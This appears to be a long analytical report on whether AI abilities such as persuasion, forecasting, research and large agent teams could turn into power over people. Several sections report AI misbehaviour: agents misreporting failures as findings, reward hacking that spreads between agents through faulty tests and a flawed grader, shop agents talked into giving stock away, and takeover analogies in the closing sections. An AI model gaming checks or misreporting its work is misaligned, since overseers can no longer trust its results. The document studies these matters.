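Later training mattered more than size. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points, so a company would need about 160 times as much to gain the 3.5 points that separated the two versions of GPT-4o. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it changed the model, and the same changes may have made it more capable in general.

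Training for persuasion is a cleaner comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a program to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. A language model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the program picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, which many laptops could run, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older and far larger GPT-4o. A developer can therefore make a model more persuasive without adding much general intelligence.

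However, general ability did help. Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models the same conversational training, so the models differed mainly in how much computing power had gone into their earlier training. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in that computing power. This is some of the best evidence that an ability can improve without special training for it, and that the improvement can be slow.

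Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with claims that a listener could check. Instructing them to tell stories, appeal to the listener's values or draw out personal experiences worked less well. Knowledge and speed partly replaced social skill, as defenders of the argument expect. But the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Personal information had only a small effect in the experiments, which counts against the idea that an AI could win over an official by building a detailed model of them. The models were given only a few facts about each participant, such as age, party and reasons for an opinion, and these helped by less than half a point on average. Access to years of an official's emails might help more.

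None of this shows that an AI could persuade a guard to open a door. A person who shifts 12 points on a survey about British politics risks nothing by doing so, and Narayanan and Kapoor make this criticism of most persuasion tests. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Forecasting

Judgement under uncertainty improved more suddenly. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest in which AI systems, or bots, predict real events. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The main comparison with people is between the combined forecasts of the ten best bots and those of ten professional forecasters. The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and a score of 0 would mean that the two teams did equally well.

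| Contest | Bot team's points per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In summer 2026, the difference between the teams was so small that, if they were equally good, one at least as large would occur by chance about 93% of the time. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, human professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Most bots were much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

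Two other comparisons gave similar results. In July, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with human superforecasters. But these superforecasters had last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical estimate of how they would do on later questions. No AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines, until September, when AI systems took the top two places.

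de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close. De Neufville now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the contest results support him.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events. That prediction mostly stands so far, because the best systems have caught up with the professionals but not clearly passed them. If the systems stay level with the professionals for several more years, the most likely explanation is that nobody can predict such events much better. For the missing-qualities objection, catching up matters more than pulling ahead, because a year and a half ago AI seemed to lack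 sound judgement about an uncertain future.

The contests test only one kind of judgement, though. The organisers choose questions with clear answers and deadlines, and the forecasters supply probabilities. A strategist has to decide which questions matter.

### Asking questions, bargaining and running a shop

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and general physicians diagnosed simulated patients. As in real practice, both had to decide for themselves what to ask and which tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians who could look things up were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

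The answer to a good diagnostic question rules out many of the remaining possibilities, and the system was evidently much better at finding such questions. That skill is part of practical judgement, but the task was always to name the disease, and each case had a correct answer. It is also much easier to get a clear story from a simulated patient than from someone who is frightened, confused or embarrassed.

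There is less evidence on negotiation. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant agents were especially good at getting a larger share for themselves. So participants could give a model a useful social manner just by asking for one. Both sides were machines, so the results don't show how well the agents would bargain with people.

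Running a business requires many of the disputed qualities at once. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. Newer models ran the shop considerably better later that year, but reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI running a vending machine in their own office to give away its stock.

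These shopkeepers failed because they were too eager to please, more than because of poor reasoning. They knew that a shop has to charge more for its goods than it pays for them. Developers may have caused this fault of temperament by training the models to be helpful. These models are now about a year old or older, and the improvement within a few months of 2025 is a good reason not to assume that today's models have the same weakness.

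### Originality and research judgement

Creativity seems the easiest quality to establish, given what AI did in mathematics in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to contain something that generations of mathematicians had not thought of, which shows creativity whether one person or a large team of AI agents found it.

AI has produced original work even though intelligence and creativity are only weakly correlated in people. But a mathematician who wants to prove a famous conjecture already knows that the question is worth answering and what would count as success. Most research begins without that knowledge, so researchers have to choose a question, decide what evidence would settle it and notice when an approach is failing. They often call this skill research taste.

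In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two AI papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and internet access. The people who wrote the original papers then marked the agents' papers as they would mark submissions to a leading conference.

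The agents did all the programming and ran the experiments without help, and they suggested directions similar to those the human researchers had taken. But both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' judgement was a worse problem than their originality. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, at least as high as on any other criterion. The agents tested good hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, then presented the lack of a result as a substantial finding. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these systems identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

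Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults, so a single badly designed agent doesn't explain them, though stronger models have come out since.

Epoch AI has more recently tested models on a wider range of tasks, taken from its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

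The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues also describe a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 that was too cluttered to read easily, even though the model had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style.

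No model passed any task in the November round. Hong reports that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last fault may be the most serious for self-improvement, because a system that can't recognise better work has little to guide it towards producing any.

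GPT-6.2 Astra's scores averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2's averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's overall index of benchmarks. Two systems can have nearly the same general ability, as benchmarks measure it, and still differ a great deal in how well they do a job, because a general factor leaves out some of what affects performance.

### Why AI's abilities are so uneven

In November 2026, the management scholar Ethan Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models were "almost" artificial general intelligence, which he defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This definition leaves out dealing with other people. He found that the remaining gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

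There are two main explanations of the gaps. One is that general ability does spread to other skills, but with a delay. Patel accepts that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but still can't do the work of a video editor. However, he points out that it is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. He thinks improvements in AI spread because the methods behind them are general. Researchers invented the transformer to translate text, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them for many other kinds of work.

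According to the other explanation, AI is strong only where somebody can check the answers. A computer can mark a model's practice attempts at mathematics, but not a research plan whose value becomes clear only after months of work by experts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot learn to choose hypotheses, or to recognise that an approach has failed, by trying to raise a score. On this view, more progress on benchmarks will do little to improve AI's open-ended work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, said in November that the gap between the two was growing.

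Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Forecasts, diagnoses and attempts at persuasion can all be scored, so success at them could come from general ability or from practice with feedback. Epoch AI's tests fit the practice explanation better, because the same models did well on defined tasks and badly on open-ended ones. Yet one of those tasks, making a basic chart, became so easy for AI that Epoch AI dropped it from the test and now partly automates it. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the best score also rose 17 points within weeks.

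The video game Slay the Spire complicates the second explanation. Players build a deck of cards as they go and must plan far ahead. Over six months of 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, the leading models went from barely being able to win to winning more than 90% of games at the basic level. At the hardest level, the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. A computer can easily check who has won a game, so checkable results are not enough by themselves to make AI superhuman. Developers may also have to train for the task, or the models may need to become better planners.

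The game's sequel came out in 2026, so the models had much less information about it. GPT-6 Astra still won 35% of games at the hardest level, although that level is easier than the original's hardest level and the best human players win about 95%. This result is evidence that a model's skill extends beyond the tasks it has practised, at least to closely related ones.

The second explanation is less reassuring than it seems, because many harmful skills produce results that are easy to check. A hacker knows whether the break-in worked, a fraudster knows whether the victim paid, and Hackenburg's team could measure how far each conversation moved someone's opinion. If AI becomes strong only where there is feedback, it could be excellent at hacking, fraud and persuasion but remain poor at long-term strategy and at choosing research. People who wanted to misuse it could supply the strategy themselves.

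To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to separate general improvement from training for a particular skill. A company could train a series of increasingly capable models on mathematics and programming alone, test them on new open-ended tasks, and have experts judge the work without knowing whether a person or a machine did it. The experiment with identically trained open models did something similar for persuasion and found a slow but real gain.

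If research judgement, negotiation and strategy improved along with mathematics in such a test, general ability would be spreading, and the size of the improvement would show how fast. If they improved only after developers found ways to score them, while mathematics scores had been rising all along, the second explanation would be right. The tests of open-ended research could provide an earlier hint. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with more papers and stronger models. A jump from clear rejection to acceptance would be hard to explain as a gain on checkable tasks alone, unless developers had meanwhile trained their models to write such papers.

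## What speed, memory and many copies add in practice

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, even if the model's abilities are uneven. In 2026, several companies had large teams of agents work on a single problem. The results were very impressive in mathematics and more mixed in other fields.

### What the largest teams did

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to rewrite it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

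OpenAI's staff made several important choices. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations never break down and others to look for a proof that they can. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group, and the successful group worked with this kind of guidance.

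The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. A person thinking at the speed Epoch AI assumes for humans would need roughly 2,200 working years to think through that much text. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the cost in the millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

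Credit for the result is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, and accepts that the pair came first on the version of the Euler problem with an outside force. It says anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. OpenAI also says it began the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, so even by its own account people elsewhere influenced its decision to spend so much. Quanta Magazine credits AI in its headline, *AI Has Solved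 One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and mathematicians at OpenAI in the line below.

Two other projects translated existing human proofs into Lean. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In August 2026, one Anthropic researcher and dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a computer-checkable version. It contains 29,511 theorems, by Anthropic's count, and about 13 million lines of code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, said that we learn nothing new about mathematics from it but a great deal about what this kind of translation can now achieve, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

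The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of mathematical symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. The company Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents produced a Lean version in 24 days and exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), names 31 human contributors and includes the plan they gave the agents at the start.

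Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

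### Why a thousand agents are not a thousand times as fast

Anthropic later repeated the Fermat project with 1,000 agents, a newer model and no researcher steering them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team, and used a third as many tokens. They therefore produced tokens only about three times as fast, although there were probably more than ten times as many agents. The rest of the speedup came from needing fewer tokens. Anthropic also helped the agents by giving them 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas, or minor results, from the first project.

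The simplest reason why extra workers bring shrinking gains is that some steps have to wait for others. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the effect for computer processors in 1967. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers divide the rest perfectly, the job gets done faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are spent on steps that must be done in sequence. With 10 agents, the other 90 hours shrink to 9, so the job takes 19 hours. With 1,000 agents, it takes just over 10 hours. Adding agents never shortens the 10 sequential hours, so the team can never be more than 10 times as fast as one agent.

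| Share that must happen in sequence | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

A faster model can speed up steps that more copies can't. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If the whole job were producing text, this mode could raise the limit from 10 to 25. It wouldn't shorten the wait for an experiment or another program to finish.

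A Chinese project illustrates how long these sequences can be. FormaTheoria, a system built by a team led from Tsinghua University, translated four major theorems from the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The science journalist Han Yangmei (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the proof of the last theorem involved 30,298 mathematical statements, and that the longest chain in which each statement depended on the one before had 458 links. If every statement took equally long, even unlimited agents could finish only about 66 times as fast as one. The actual speedup from working in parallel was 4.2 times. To avoid conflicts, FormaTheoria made changes that could affect the whole proof one at a time.

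Amdahl's law assumes that workers never repeat each other's work or need to talk, but real teams do both. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million, too many for every agent to keep up with all the others. A leader who hands out the work solves that problem, but then everybody may have to wait for the leader.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. Suppose a problem has many possible approaches, each with an independent 1% chance of working. A hundred agents have a 63% chance of at least one success if they each try a different approach, but only a 1% chance if they all try the same one. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their branch of a software project the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive,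 more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

The economist Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, because the Einsteins would all have had the same biases (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since a model is much easier to alter than a brain.

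Trammell also sees a gap in the usual mathematics of an intelligence explosion. The growth equation allows for duplicated work, but it assumes that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But even a billion of today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell argues that only so many researchers can be useful at any moment, and that better tools for dividing and combining work raise that limit. If those tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or automation may speed up growth without causing an explosion.

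### Teams against single agents

In an early comparison, Anthropic found that a team of Claude agents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that the team used 3.75 times as many tokens, so some of the gain came from doing more work. Epoch AI argues that the gain was still real, because a single agent of that time couldn't have held that much text in its context window and used it well.

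A more recent Anthropic experiment compared two ways of using many agents to find security flaws in software. In the first, each agent searched its own part of the code alone. In the second, 45 agents chose where to look, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the coordinated agents found 266 using 27 million. The coordinated agents found about three times as many flaws per token, but Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on each project's core code, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside it. Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient in the code that both searched. The coordinated agents also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

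Coordination can also make a group worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of people fail in the same way, because they discuss what everybody already knows and overlook what only one member knows.

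Teams of agents have the most trouble when the agents depend on one another's work. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game, and the larger teams got a smaller share of their work into the shared program. Some newer models avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files, and only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared work and got most of it accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, mainly because the agents had poor taste in games, and adding more agents with the same taste couldn't correct that.

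In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do. The network scientist Petter Holme adds in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups can produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and that nobody knows which will prevail among AI agents.

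OpenAI produced the Navier–Stokes proof with a much more capable model as well as a very large team of agents, so the proof does not refute Naam. About 100 agents running that model were enough for the Euler problem. To find out what the extra agents added, OpenAI would have to give Navier–Stokes to a smaller group with the same model and the same total number of tokens. Until someone runs such a test, Naam's doubts about copies alone are reasonable. They are much less reassuring about AI companies, which can add agents and improve the model at the same time.

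### When agents learn to cheat from each other

A group that shares useful ideas can share bad ones just as easily. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or accept failure.

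When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Seeing a teammate cheat had the larger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents can infer from an accepted cheat that the rule doesn't matter, and they can learn even from a rejected one how to pass a test that correct code fails.

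Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Warnings greatly reduced cheating if they came early enough. In the networks, they kept the share of cheating at 12% after three rounds. In a smaller test, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% cheated even after a warning.

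Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing a cheat accepted, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

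In a Google DeepMind experiment, cheating spread among AI agents although nobody had planted it. A hundred agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems and shared every successful answer in a library. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that one agent discovered a flaw in the system that judged the answers, and that the trick for exploiting it spread through the library and then through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Others challenged the cheating without human prompting.

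This is a serious weakness for a research team. If one agent finds a way to make a new training method look better than it is, thousands of others may build on the false result before a person notices. Reviewers that are copies of the same model may not help, since they could miss the same faults.

### What agents can remember

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Claude Fable 5's holds 1 million tokens, according to a tutorial by Noqta. That is about as much as a person thinks in four working days, and no person could recall all of that word for word.

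But agents fill this space quickly. If the Navier–Stokes agents shared the work equally, each produced about 13 million tokens, enough to fill such a window 13 times. Agents on long jobs therefore have to summarise their work and discard the rest, as FormaTheoria did hundreds of times. Every summary can lose a detail that matters later, and a model may also overlook or confuse details still in view. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that similar passages of code in a long text could confuse language models.

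After a task ends, an agent keeps only what it or its developers saved, because ordinary use doesn't change the model. Martin explains that early attempts at the Fermat project failed because the agents lost track of what the team had already done. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by recording how each statement depended on others and which ones were ready to prove. Anthropic says it also kept a plain-language description of every theorem so that agents could find and reuse earlier work. In the second project, the 1,000 agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks and leave notes.

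Written records work well for mathematics because a proved theorem is useful even to someone who doesn't know how its author found it. In other work, they may be a poor substitute for experience. People who have spent years in a job know which colleague to ask and which rule everyone ignores, and often haven't written any of this down.

One of Vaid's experiments roughly measures how much notes can carry over. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on less than a fifth of the effect. It was good that the cheating faded, but a useful habit might fade in the same way. The comparison is only suggestive, because a tendency to break rules is not the same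 as a skill.

A company can turn experience into skill by training the model further. OpenAI did this during the Navier–Stokes effort and moved its agents to the improved version when it was ready. But someone has to choose the data, run the training and check the result. The AI salespeople who gain ten careers' worth of experience every day would need to learn continually from their conversations, without a clear measure of which ones went well. Until models can do that, a thousand copies can gain experience without any of them getting better at sales.

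### Which work gains most

Copies add most when a job splits into many independent parts and a computer can check each part with little computation. The search for security flaws fits this description almost perfectly, since an agent can examine one program without waiting for results from another. Amdahl's law is also less of a limit there, because it restricts how quickly a team can finish one job, while a company with more agents can search more programs.

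Formal mathematics suits teams of agents almost as well. Some proofs require long chains of steps, but the proof checker Lean rejects a faulty step before others build on it, and the growing proof serves as the team's memory. An open problem is harder to divide because nobody knows the parts in advance. Many agents can still try different approaches if something makes them differ. OpenAI's staff did this by giving groups of agents opposite goals.

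Software projects gain less from extra agents once the parts have to fit together. When Anthropic had agents work on a program with many separate failing tests, each agent could take a different test. The same agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one enormous program. Sonnet 5's results suggest that better models may reduce this problem.

In AI research, agents can write code and run small experiments in parallel, but training a leading model takes months, and each generation has to wait for the one before. Trammell suggests measuring how much extra agents help by giving larger and larger groups of them a fixed amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The test would show how many agents are useful before extra ones mostly repeat one another's work, and repeating it with better tools would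 show how fast that number can grow.

Speed, memory and extra copies help least with work that has to wait for slow processes in the outside world. The Claude agents found the CRISPR-like system in existing data in 21 hours. Its function was still unknown weeks later, and another 950 agents reading the same databases could not replace the laboratory experiments needed to establish it.

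## Does ability turn into power?

Even if an AI system had every ability the argument requires, from programming to persuasion, the people opposing it would still own the buildings, command the police and control the bank accounts. Nobody has seen a superhuman system try to overcome that disadvantage, so most of the evidence comes from comparing people, species, societies and chess players. Today's systems add some direct evidence about hacking and how readily people give AI authority.

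### Clever people and powerful people

More intelligent people tend to be more successful, but how much more depends on the kind of success. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) collected correlations from many meta-analyses.

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Education completed | 0.56 |
| Status of occupation | 0.43 |
| Productivity of the group a person leads | 0.33 |
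| Becoming a leader in a group | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.20 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 |

*Intelligence and leadership* (2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. Correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many of the samples raised it to 0.27.

Intelligence has a correlation of 0.20 with income, which means it accounts for only 4% of the variation. Parents' income has the same correlation, and education reaches 0.29. Income is hard to predict from anything researchers have measured, so the low correlation for intelligence is weak support for the view that power comes from elsewhere.

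People in top positions are usually clever but seldom the cleverest. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used tests that the Swedish military gave to nearly all 18-year-old men. Their data cover 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom later ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 0.1% for income. Psychologists' ratings of qualities such as persistence and emotional stability predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive tests did. Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits seem necessary for reaching the top but are far from sufficient.

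It is unclear whether extra intelligence still helps near the top of the pay scale. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that average ability stopped rising with pay above about €60,000 a year. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. But *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary analysis of similar Finnish data, found no plateau. The relationship became steeper near the top, and Terviö could not explain why the Finnish and Swedish results differed.

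All of these studies compare people with other people, who differ from one another much less than a superintelligence would differ from anyone. This matters because a correlation depends on how much the people in the sample vary. Suppose that each standard deviation of intelligence raises income by b standard deviations, and that everything else affecting income stays the same. If intelligence then varied s times as much as it does among people, the correlation would be:

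r = b·s / √(b²·s² + 1 − b²)

If the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.20 among people, it rises to 0.52 when intelligence varies three times as much and to 0.90 when it varies ten times as much, with everything else unchanged. Intelligence can therefore explain most of the differences in power across a wide enough range, even if it explains little of them among people.

The formula assumes that each extra unit of intelligence helps by the same amount, but some evidence suggests otherwise. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) asked followers, colleagues and bosses to rate the leadership of 379 mid-level managers. The ratings rose with the manager's IQ up to about 120 and then fell. According to Simonton's theory, people find it hard to follow a leader who is much cleverer than they are. Simplifying the message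 doesn't easily solve this, because it would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others.

The limit may not apply to an AI that talks to each person separately, because it could tailor its message to each one. But the study measured how people rated their managers, and some people may rate any machine poorly as a leader.

The most intelligent people do not always rise to the top in their careers. This is good evidence that a slightly superhuman reasoner would not automatically end up in charge, but weak evidence about a system whose advantage over people is much larger than any person's advantage over a colleague.

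### Chimpanzees and accumulated culture

People who expect intelligence to bring power often compare humans with chimpanzees. The human brain has about three times the mass of a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees' survival now depends largely on what humans decide. If a difference of that size gave humans so much power over chimpanzees, a superintelligence might have as much power over humans.

The writer David Chapman argues in *Better without AI* that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave people much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and Chapman thinks cultural evolution probably caused this. The industrial revolution increased human power enormously, almost certainly without any increase in innate intelligence.

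*Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that humans may have needed only enough intelligence for complex language to become powerful. Language then allowed billions of people to combine what they had learned by trial and error. If so, an AI could be far more intelligent than people without gaining a comparable advantage, because people already have language.

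Chapman's claim about prehistory goes too far. Tens of thousands of years before farming, people had reached Australia by boat and were living in Arctic Siberia, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. But these people depended on boats, clothing and hunting methods that earlier generations had developed, so Chapman is probably right that culture accounts for most of what they achieved.

Learning a culture takes intelligence, though. Chimpanzees raised in human homes learn very little of the culture around them. Human brains let people learn from others and add to what they knew, and they slowly gained power as the knowledge accumulated. If so, the comparison with chimpanzees supports the claim that intelligence can lead to overwhelming power, but not the claim that it does so quickly.

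The long delay in human history is a poor guide to how long AI would take to turn ability into power. Training gives AI systems much of the world's written culture at once, so they don't have to spend 100,000 years inventing farming and writing, as early humans did. They can also pass on some of what they learn by copying files, whereas each human child needs many years to catch up with the previous generation.

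However, culture also includes things that nobody can download. A system that has read every book about steel still has no steelworks. Much of what skilled workers know isn't in the books either, and the institutions that organise their work belong to people.

People can also use what AI discovers, whereas chimpanzees can't use human inventions to defend themselves. When an AI system finds a proof or a security flaw, its owners get the result and can often check it with other software. To have the kind of advantage that humans have over chimpanzees, AI would need to build up knowledge that people couldn't understand or obtain. That could happen if AI systems did most research for other AI systems, but greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

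### What the Spanish conquests show

Human societies have sometimes overpowered much larger ones without being innately more intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who debated Erdil, has cited these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover because in each, a small group with better technology and more experience defeated an empire.

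Tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers fought beside fewer than 1,000 Spaniards in the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out of the city in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, the survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. Without these allies, the expedition would probably have ended there.

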